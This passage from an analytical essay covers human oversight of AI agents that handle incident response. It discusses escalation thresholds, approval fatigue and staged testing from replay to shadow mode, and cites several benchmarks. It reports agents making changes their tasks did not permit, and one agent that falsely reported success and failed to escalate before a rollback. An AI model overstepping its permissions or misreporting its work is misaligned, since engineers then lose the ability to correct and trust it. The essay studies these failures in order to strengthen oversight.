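If p is 90 per cent and W is 240, this is about 27 minutes. Only the delay still to come matters, because acting now can't recover the minutes already lost. If nobody has answered for 20 minutes but someone is likely to answer in the next five, the agent should keep waiting. If everyone is unreachable until morning, the calculation favours a rollback, provided its effects are reversible. The company should decide beforehand whether it accepts that conclusion.

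Approvals need a time limit too. If an engineer wakes at 03:30 and approves a plan from 02:47, the system may have changed since the plan was written. The agent should check the plan's conditions again before it acts and send a new request if any no longer hold.

### Keeping approval from becoming routine

The cost rule has so far assumed that people catch every mistake, but they often approve requests out of habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people stop paying close attention after many prompts, which it calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding agent approve 97 per cent of its permission requests.

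Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a test by Anthropic, people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent, according to Hyrax, a website that summarises the results. They caught about 17 per cent early in a session and 5 per cent after more than 50 prompts. An automatic classifier caught 89 per cent. Anthropic used these results to support making the classifier the default in its own product, and approving commands in a coding session differs from approving a rollback when called at night. Even so, the results suggest that an engineer's approval doesn't by itself make a rollback safe.

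Poor review changes the cost rule. If s is the share of wrong rollbacks that the reviewer stops, and the reviewer approves all the correct ones, the threshold becomes:

p > (s × W) / (s × W + L)

With W at 240 and L at 15, the threshold is 94 per cent, as before, if the reviewer is perfect. It falls to 69 per cent if the reviewer stops 13.6 per cent of mistakes, and to 44 per cent if the reviewer stops 5 per cent. The threshold falls because asking still causes a delay but prevents few mistakes, not because the agent is safer. A company in this position should improve its reviews or restrict the agent further, since lowering the threshold would mean accepting the extra outages.

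One improvement is for the agent to ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each request uses up some of a reviewer's limited attention, so escalating everything can be less safe than escalating selectively. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that Microsoft similarly wants agents to escalate only uncertain or higher-impact actions. A reviewer can read five requests carefully, but may be approving them without looking by the three-hundredth. If most requests turn out to be false alarms, the reviewer may instead start rejecting them all, including the ones that would end a real outage.

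Replacing requests with rules written in advance may let more overreach through. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Those who wrote four rules at the start blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those whom the agent asked as it went along. This figure comes from an initial sample with only 16 people in the group that wrote rules, and 18 actions may be too few to tire the people answering requests. The result suggests that people struggle to foresee what an agent will do, so a company should test its rules against past incidents before relying on them.

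For the requests that remain, several measures can help:

- Reserve the strongest confirmation for actions that are hard to undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study in which software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts, suggests this.
- Watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats as a sign of fading attention. It also recommends rotating reviewers and keeping approval away from anyone who benefits from it.
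- Require the engineer to open the evidence before approving, as Zhao and colleagues suggest.
- Include an occasional practice request that is plainly wrong, with no live system attached, and record how many reviewers reject it. The company then has its own estimate of s.

### Should agents answer alerts first?

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that companies set few alerts because human attention is scarce, and that agents remove this limit. He wants agents to examine thousands of weak signals, close false alarms with a written reason, fix what they can and call an engineer only for something "genuinely novel", with the evidence ready.

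Hochstein accepts that agents will handle many incidents, but he worries about the complex ones they can't. Tane expects agents to call a person for these, but Hochstein thinks they may first attempt a repair and make matters worse. People would then join late and have to understand the original fault, the failed repairs and the agents' behaviour all at once. They might also have to fight agents that are still making changes. He doesn't expect better models to solve this, because he thinks they will behave in more complex ways but no more like a human colleague.

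The disagreement is largely about whether an agent can recognise when a problem is beyond its abilities. The evidence on this favours Hochstein. Agents in FaulT-Bench often found faults in healthy networks, and the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested had very different thresholds for asking. But Hochstein's scenario depends on agents being free to keep trying repairs. If a failed repair automatically blocks further changes and calls an engineer, the agent doesn't have to recognise that the problem is beyond it.

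Tane's practical advice is also more cautious than his general argument. He suggests starting with one noisy alert, giving an agent read access only, and comparing its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks. He wants agents to send many of their fixes to an engineer as proposed code changes, with the evidence attached. A read-only agent can safely examine thousands of weak signals, but if it could also roll back systems, each signal would be another chance to act on a false alarm.

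Anthropic's on-call agent mostly works in this limited way. Claude investigates and proposes fixes, and people usually review and deploy them. In one incident, Claude traced 44 missing tests to a setting that someone had switched on that morning and judged it safe to switch off. An engineer asked a colleague to do so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal.

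The company's example of a paging rule is less convincing. It would page an engineer if more than 2 per cent of requests failed for over five minutes outside a known deployment window, and otherwise only record the event. As written, the rule wouldn't page anyone about a fault caused by a deployment, which is one of the most common kinds.

Malik, who works in Microsoft's Azure networking division, makes the strongest claim for full autonomy. His June 2026 paper reports that a system of agents at a major cloud provider resolves over 90 per cent of incidents of well-understood types without human help. He writes that repairs that took hours now take minutes, and that the agents act needlessly in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, with no effect visible to customers.

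If these figures are accurate, they show that agents can do routine network repairs very well. But Malik, the paper's only author, reports on his own employer's kind of system and doesn't give the number of incidents, so readers can't tell whether the 90 per cent is based on 100 cases or 100,000. The figure also covers only well-understood faults. If those made up 40 per cent of all incidents, the agents would resolve about 36 per cent of the total. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting both eligible and attempted cases because a system can raise its success rate by attempting only easy incidents.

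The 5 per cent is also hard to interpret, because it includes unnecessary repairs but apparently not wrong repairs for real faults. The share of correct actions could therefore be well below 95 per cent. That may be acceptable in a network with spare equipment, where a wrong repair to one device often does little harm, but it would be too low for the payout company, where W is 240 and the threshold is 94 per cent.

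Independent evidence is still scarce. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 22 systems built on language models and found that 14 only gave advice, six could investigate without changing anything, and two could make changes. They found no controlled comparison in production that measured both recovery and harm for either of those two. Until such comparisons exist, a company can adopt Tane's first steps with little risk, but it has no good reason to assume that its agent will call someone in time.

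## Testing an agent before it may act alone

An operator can find out whether an agent calls someone in time only by putting it in situations where it should. The first tests should run where a wrong action harms nobody, and each later stage should bring the agent closer to production.

| Stage | What passing shows | Changes that require a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replayed incidents | The agent chooses the repair that experts chose for known faults | Model, instructions or tools |
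| 2. Injected faults | Its repairs work on a running system, and they last | Model, instructions, tools or permissions |
| 3. Healthy but unusual states | It leaves a busy or changing system alone | Model, instructions, detector, threshold or scheduled jobs |
| 4. Missing or contradictory data | It asks when it lacks essential information | Model, instructions or data sources |
| 5. Shadow mode | It rarely proposes a wrong action under real conditions | Model, detector, threshold or the design of the service |
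| 6. Approved actions | Its repairs work in production with its real permissions | Model, types of action or permissions |
| 7. Limited independent action | It does little harm without a reviewer, within narrow limits | Model, or any widening of the limits |

When an agent's model changes, its operator should start again from the first stage. In SRE-Marathon, which tests agents on a continuous stream of alerts, Tian and colleagues ran the same agents with two different models. Switching models raised Codex's score from 8.1 to 20.4 out of 100, but the same switch lowered another agent's score from 23.5 to 8.2. An operator who rents a model should therefore specify a dated version, so that the supplier can't replace it unnoticed.

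### Replaying past incidents

In a replay, the agent receives the telemetry from a past incident and proposes a repair. Google runs replays every night. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe tests, based on a rolling collection of recent incidents, that a new version of an agent must pass before release.

The correct answers come in three grades. Software labels Bronze incidents by rules of thumb, and human experts verify the Gold data. Software also produces the Silver labels, but Google measures their reliability against Gold and sets a minimum quality. To collect Gold labels with little effort, the incident system suggests which repair ended an incident, and the on-call engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. A tired engineer may accept a wrong suggestion, so even Gold data probably contains some mistakes.

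The grades matter because wrong labels distort the result. Suppose an agent's repair matches the Bronze label in 900 of 1,000 incidents. Experts then find that 90 of the 900 matching repairs were wrong, as were their labels, and that 10 of the other 100 repairs were right. The agent was correct in 810 + 10 = 820 incidents, or 82 per cent instead of 90.

In Google's test, a language model grades the agent's investigation and ordinary code scores the repair. The repair counts as correct only if it matches the Gold answer exactly, including the program and version. An exact match is the right standard for rollbacks because version 41 may be safe when version 40 isn't. Google doesn't publish the pass mark or the number of incidents, so outsiders can't tell how strict the test is.

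A replay also can't show what a different repair would have done. A collection of incidents probably contains few nights when nothing was wrong, and a rolling collection eventually drops the recording of a job that runs once a year. Google also uses failures to improve its agents, which is sensible, but an incident used this way is no longer a fair test. Operators should reserve some incidents for testing and keep recordings of unusual nights permanently.

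### Injecting faults into a live system

The second stage lets the agent act. SREGym, which Clark and colleagues published in May 2026, tests repairs as well as diagnoses on small cloud applications with artificial traffic. After each repair, a program checks that the fault is gone and the system is healthy. Each agent attempted all 90 problems three times with background disturbances and three times without.

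| Agent | Model | Repaired, without / with disturbances | Diagnosed and repaired, without / with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| STRATUS | Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |

The averages combine very different results for different types of fault. Without disturbances, Claude Code diagnosed and repaired 61 per cent of the problems from older tests, but only 28 per cent of 13 problems of new kinds. In one of these, a failing disk returned errors to the databases. In nine runs, none of the agents suggested checking the disk, and they blamed the application instead. An operations agent with that diagnosis might well roll back the application, which would not fix the disk.

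Clark and colleagues also warn that some tests are too easy to pass without a real repair. In ITBench, an older set of tests, a simple loop that restarts programs passes eight of the 18 repair problems, only one fewer than STRATUS solved. The restarts clear the alert but leave the defect in place.

An operator can check the test itself by first running three crude programs through it: one that does nothing, one that restarts everything and one that always rolls back. If any of them scores well, the test needs better checks.

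*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) used stricter checks and newer models. Its 20 tasks run on three realistic applications. After the agent finishes, the service must stay healthy under three minutes of fresh traffic, and the repair must survive a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault. The agent also must not have changed anything outside a permitted list.

The best configuration passed 64.3 per cent of the time. Averaged over all reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44. The two weakest of the ten models, Grok 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.3, each passed 26 per cent of the time. Among the eight models with the same five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose only from 39 per cent at the lowest setting to 44 at the highest.

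Of 1,948 failures, 448 involved a change the task didn't permit, and in 782 the repair didn't last. In 1,638 runs, the agent carried out every step of the reference solution, but 41 per cent of those runs still failed. Some agents stopped before the system had recovered, and others broke something with a further change. Runs without further changes passed 70 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent for the rest. Part of that gap may be because agents keep making changes when a repair hasn't worked, but it is still a good reason to block further changes until a health check finishes.

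### Comparing the agent with doing nothing

A test that counts successful repairs can miss the harm an agent does along the way. SRE-Marathon, published in September 2026, also measures how much users suffered. A request counts as degraded if it fails or takes longer than 2.5 seconds. Tian and colleagues run the same faults a second time without an agent and compare the two runs:

degradation level = degraded requests with the agent / degraded requests without it

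If users have 240 degraded requests when nobody acts and 300 when the agent does, the level is 125 per cent, and users would have been better off without the agent.

The table gives each method's score out of 100 and its degradation level, both averaged over three applications. Runbook follows fixed rules and uses no model.

| Method | Score, Kimi K2.5 | Score, GPT-5.6 Luna | Degradation, Kimi K2.5 | Degradation, GPT-5.6 Luna |
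|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | 41.3 | 31.3 | 92.1% | 84.5% |
| ORBIT | 25.6 | 25.9 | 92.8% | 98.6% |
| ReAct | 25.4 | 16.3 | 86.9% | 100.8% |
| RAG | 23.5 | 8.2 | 150.5% | 93.5% |
| OpsMem | 19.8 | 21.0 | 124.3% | 77.4% |
| COCA | 19.6 | 28.0 | 132.3% | 87.6% |
| Claude Code | 13.4 | 14.3 | 103.1% | 80.7% |
| Codex | 8.1 | 20.4 | 131.7% | 85.6% |
| OpenSRE | 3.7 | 8.3 | 99.7% | 92.5% |
| Runbook | 33.5 (no model) | – | 111.0% (no model) | – |

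A method can score well and still leave users worse off. Runbook came second, although users had 11 per cent more degraded requests with it than without it. Its rules include rolling back whenever errors or slow responses raise an alert. Only four of its 179 actions reached a faulty service that later recovered through a repair. It scored well because the score gives equal credit for grouping alerts, locating the cause and repairing it, and Runbook was good at the first two. No method repaired more than 2.4 per cent of the faults in time.

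The test is deliberately harsh, with about six faults active at once, each lasting four to twelve minutes. ReAct repaired half of the faults in easier runs, which had only five faults and left each one in place until the end. Both models were chosen for their low price, so stronger models may do better.

The degradation figures are also noisy. ORBIT never changed anything, so its level should be 100 per cent, but the measured values are 92.8 and 98.6. With Kimi K2.5, OpsMem carried out five actions in three runs and still had a level of 124.3 per cent. Either those few actions did a lot of damage or the level varies a lot by chance. Tian and colleagues made only one recording without an agent for each comparison. An operator who copies the method should make several and check how much they differ before attributing a change to the agent.

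### Healthy but unusual states

Like SREGym, Incident-Arena contains no case in which the agent should change nothing. Of the 13 test collections that Fu and colleagues compare, including their own, only ORCA-bench fully includes such cases. But ORCA-bench uses recorded telemetry, so its agents can't change anything. FaulT-Bench, which isn't in the comparison, tests only diagnosis. An operator who wants to know whether an agent would roll back a healthy system has to build a test for it.

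The payout company could start by listing its own unusual events: a payout night, the busiest shopping day, a database migration, a product launch, and a night when another region fails and its users are moved to this one. It can reproduce each event in a test copy of the system, where the agent has a working rollback tool. The agent passes if it changes nothing, or if it asks a person when the rules require it.

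Each healthy case needs a faulty counterpart with similar measurements. For example, a payout job brings the cluster to 85 per cent load one night, and a runaway program does the same on another. The agent should leave the payout job alone and deal with the runaway program. The company should report the results for healthy and faulty cases separately. An agent that never acts passes every healthy case and one that always acts fails them all, but with equal numbers of each kind of case, both agents could average 50 per cent.

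The state also has to be new to the agent. If the records contain last month's payout night, the test shows only that the agent can find a match. The company should run the test once without such records and once with them.

Small details in a test can reveal the answer. Clark and colleagues point out that in AIOpsLab and ITBench, the agent can see the program that injects the faults and can switch it off. In a test case with no fault, an agent could look for this program, not find it, and conclude that nothing was wrong. SREGym therefore hides the program.

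The people who run the jobs should write these test cases, since they know which nights look alarming. If the model behind the agent writes them, it may leave out the situations it would misread. Google similarly requires the AI that writes code to be separate from the one that writes its tests.

### Missing or contradictory data

The fourth stage repeats the healthy and faulty cases with some of the agent's information removed or altered. The payout company's agent takes 13 inputs, so there are 13 ways to remove one and 78 ways to remove two, which is few enough to test them all.

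Removal is only the simplest variation. The test should also include a schedule that returns an empty list because it has failed, measurements that are an hour old, and sources that disagree, such as a schedule that lists a payout job when no such program is running.

The test should remove unimportant inputs as well as essential ones, because an agent that asks every time would otherwise pass.

### Patil's intent deviation score

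In her VentureBeat article, Patil argues that an agent can cause no errors and respond at normal speed while making terrible decisions. She says testers should therefore measure how far its behaviour departs from what its designers intended, using a single number she calls an intent deviation score.

Testers first record a baseline for five aspects of the agent's behaviour, then disrupt its surroundings and measure the same aspects again. Each deviation is the difference from the baseline, divided by the baseline and limited to 1:

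score = sum of weight × min(|observed − baseline| / baseline, 1)

The weights add up to 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Below 0.15 the agent is "nominal", from 0.15 to 0.40 "degraded", from 0.40 to 0.70 "critical" and above that "catastrophic". Her four phases become gradually more difficult:

1. One tool that the agent relies on works badly.
2. Telemetry is missing, out of date or contradictory.
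3. A second agent works on the same data or resources.
4. Several of these problems occur together.

An agent whose score exceeds the limit for a phase cannot move on to the next phase or to production. Patil doesn't say what the limits are. She also wants testers to repeat the affected phases after every meaningful change to an agent's configuration, tools or scope.

The formula doesn't support Patil's claim that the agent in her rollback scenario would have scored about 0.78 in phase 3 and so been kept out of production. The table shows the most each aspect could add to the score in that scenario.

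| Aspect | Weight | Most it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected tool calls | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Access to data outside its authorisation | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wrong reports of success | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Failure to escalate | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Unusual decision time | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The agent stayed within its permissions, so its data access adds nothing and the total can be at most 0.75, even with the worst possible result on everything else. The agent called the rollback tool after a score passed its threshold, as designed, and Patil doesn't mention an unusual decision time. If only the wrong report of success and the failure to escalate count, the total is 0.35. The agent would then be "degraded", for which Patil recommends alerting the on-call engineer and watching the agent more closely rather than stopping it.

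Failure to escalate was the agent's most serious mistake, yet it adds at most 0.15 to the score. An agent that never asks anyone but otherwise behaves perfectly would score exactly on the border between "nominal" and "degraded". Patil allows testers to change the weights, but any average lets good behaviour in one area hide a dangerous failure in another. It would be safer to fail any agent that acts when it should have asked, whatever else it does well.

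The formula also ignores the direction of a change, so an agent that escalates twice as often as before gets the same 0.15 as one that stops escalating. And because the score depends on the baseline, an agent that never escalated in the baseline tests can continue that way without adding to its score.

Her account of the testing is also inconsistent. She writes that the agent had been through the tests for easily reversible actions, which include phase 3, but also that phase 3 would have blocked it. None of the four phases tests the agent on a healthy system in an unfamiliar state, which is what it faced on the night of the batch job. Phase 2 might have caught the problem, but only because the agent was missing some information.

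Her phases are still useful as a list of disruptions, particularly the second agent, which many tests omit. Operators can use them in the second and fourth stages and record each result separately.

### Shadow mode

After these tests, the agent can run in shadow mode. It reads live production data and decides what to do, but software records its proposed actions instead of executing them. The agent needs only read access, so a wrong decision does no harm. Unlike a test copy, production has real traffic, real gaps in the data and many nights when nothing is wrong.

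Reviewers have to judge every proposal, using evidence the agent didn't have. If the agent proposes a rollback at 02:47 and nobody acts, the proposal was wrong if payments continue normally and the payout job finishes at 04:00. Reviewers should also examine outages for which the agent proposed nothing. They should count only proposals made before the engineers acted, since an agent that can read the engineers' messages may copy them.

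A test in shadow mode can't show how the agent's actions would affect the system. The machines never restart, for example, so the test can't show whether one rollback would trigger another.

### How many clean trials are enough

Even a perfect record proves less than it seems to. Suppose an agent has a true error rate of p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p for which this chance is 5 per cent, and for large n it is close to

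upper limit = 3 / n

After 300 trials without an error, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on an agent's error rate is about 1 per cent. An agent with that error rate would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 trials (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). If each trial is one healthy five-minute window, a 1 per cent error rate means about 86 wrong actions in a month of 8,640 windows.

| Clean trials | Upper limit for the error rate | Wrong actions a month at that rate |
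|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 259 |
| 300 | 1% | 86 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8.6 |
| 25,920 | 0.012% | 1 |

The last row corresponds to three months of windows. Three months in shadow mode without a wrong action therefore support a claim of at most one wrong action a month. That isn't very reassuring if each one could cause a four-hour outage. Supporting a claim of at most one a year would take three years without a wrong action.

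One mistake raises the limit to about 4.7 / n, so the agent would need around 470 trials instead of 300 to support the same 1 per cent limit. An operator who changes the agent after the mistake has to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different agent.

Windows aren't fully independent, since one long job fills many of them, so counting months or separate events is safer. The three months contain only three payout nights. Even if the agent makes no errors on those nights, the upper limit on its error rate for payout nights is 63 per cent (0.37³ = 0.05), so it could still be wrong on most of them. A yearly job that falls outside the three months isn't tested at all. Operators have to cover rare events like these in the third stage, where they can create as many versions of a payout night as they like.

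Repeating the same case many times doesn't solve the problem either. Incident-Arena has 3,000 trials but only 20 tasks. Fu and colleagues compared the lowest and highest reasoning settings of eight models, with 480 trials at each setting, and measured a gain of 4.6 percentage points. Allowing for the small number of tasks, the true difference could range from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 13.8.

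Real rollbacks need a separate count, because the cost rule depends on the share of them that are correct. If a wrong rollback loses 240 minutes and asking loses 15, at most 5.9 per cent of rollbacks may be wrong. Showing that an agent meets this limit takes 50 correct rollbacks in a row. A service with four suitable faults a month would need more than a year to collect them, and the operator would probably replace the model before then. If staging limits the loss from a wrong rollback to five minutes, up to 75 per cent may be wrong, and three correct rollbacks in a row are enough. Limiting the damage can therefore justify independent action much sooner than collecting a longer record, provided the limit holds in practice.

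### From approved actions to acting alone

In the sixth stage, the agent carries out real repairs after a person approves each one. This tests what shadow mode can't, including the agent's permissions, the rollback tool, the checks after each step and the effect on real users. It also shows how long engineers take to answer approval requests, which the operator needs to know for the cost rule.

The operator should judge these repairs by their results, not by the approval rate, because reviewers often approve out of habit. A proposal that an engineer rejects for good reason counts as an error, even though it did no damage. A proposal also counts as an error if the engineer has to correct it, for example by choosing a different version.

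Google follows this order. Its agents need human approval at first, and they may act alone only in specific, limited scenarios after "sustained, statistically significant success rates" against Gold data. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no figures for this either, but they tie permission to a type of scenario. A good record with restarts shouldn't qualify an agent to roll back databases.

The payout company might first let its agent roll back only one service, and only to versions the company has marked as safe, during working hours when no job is running. Engineers would receive a message each time and could stop the rollback. After one wrong rollback, the agent would return to the approval stage until the engineers understood the cause.

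The company also needs to know whether the repairs were necessary, because many alerts clear by themselves. It could make the agent wait five minutes before acting on a randomly chosen half of minor alerts. If alerts clear as often during the wait as after an immediate rollback, the rollbacks aren't helping.

After enough correct rollbacks, the company can widen one limit at a time, for instance by adding a second service or the night hours. It should start a new count for the added cases, because correct rollbacks on a quiet afternoon are weak evidence about what the agent will do at night.
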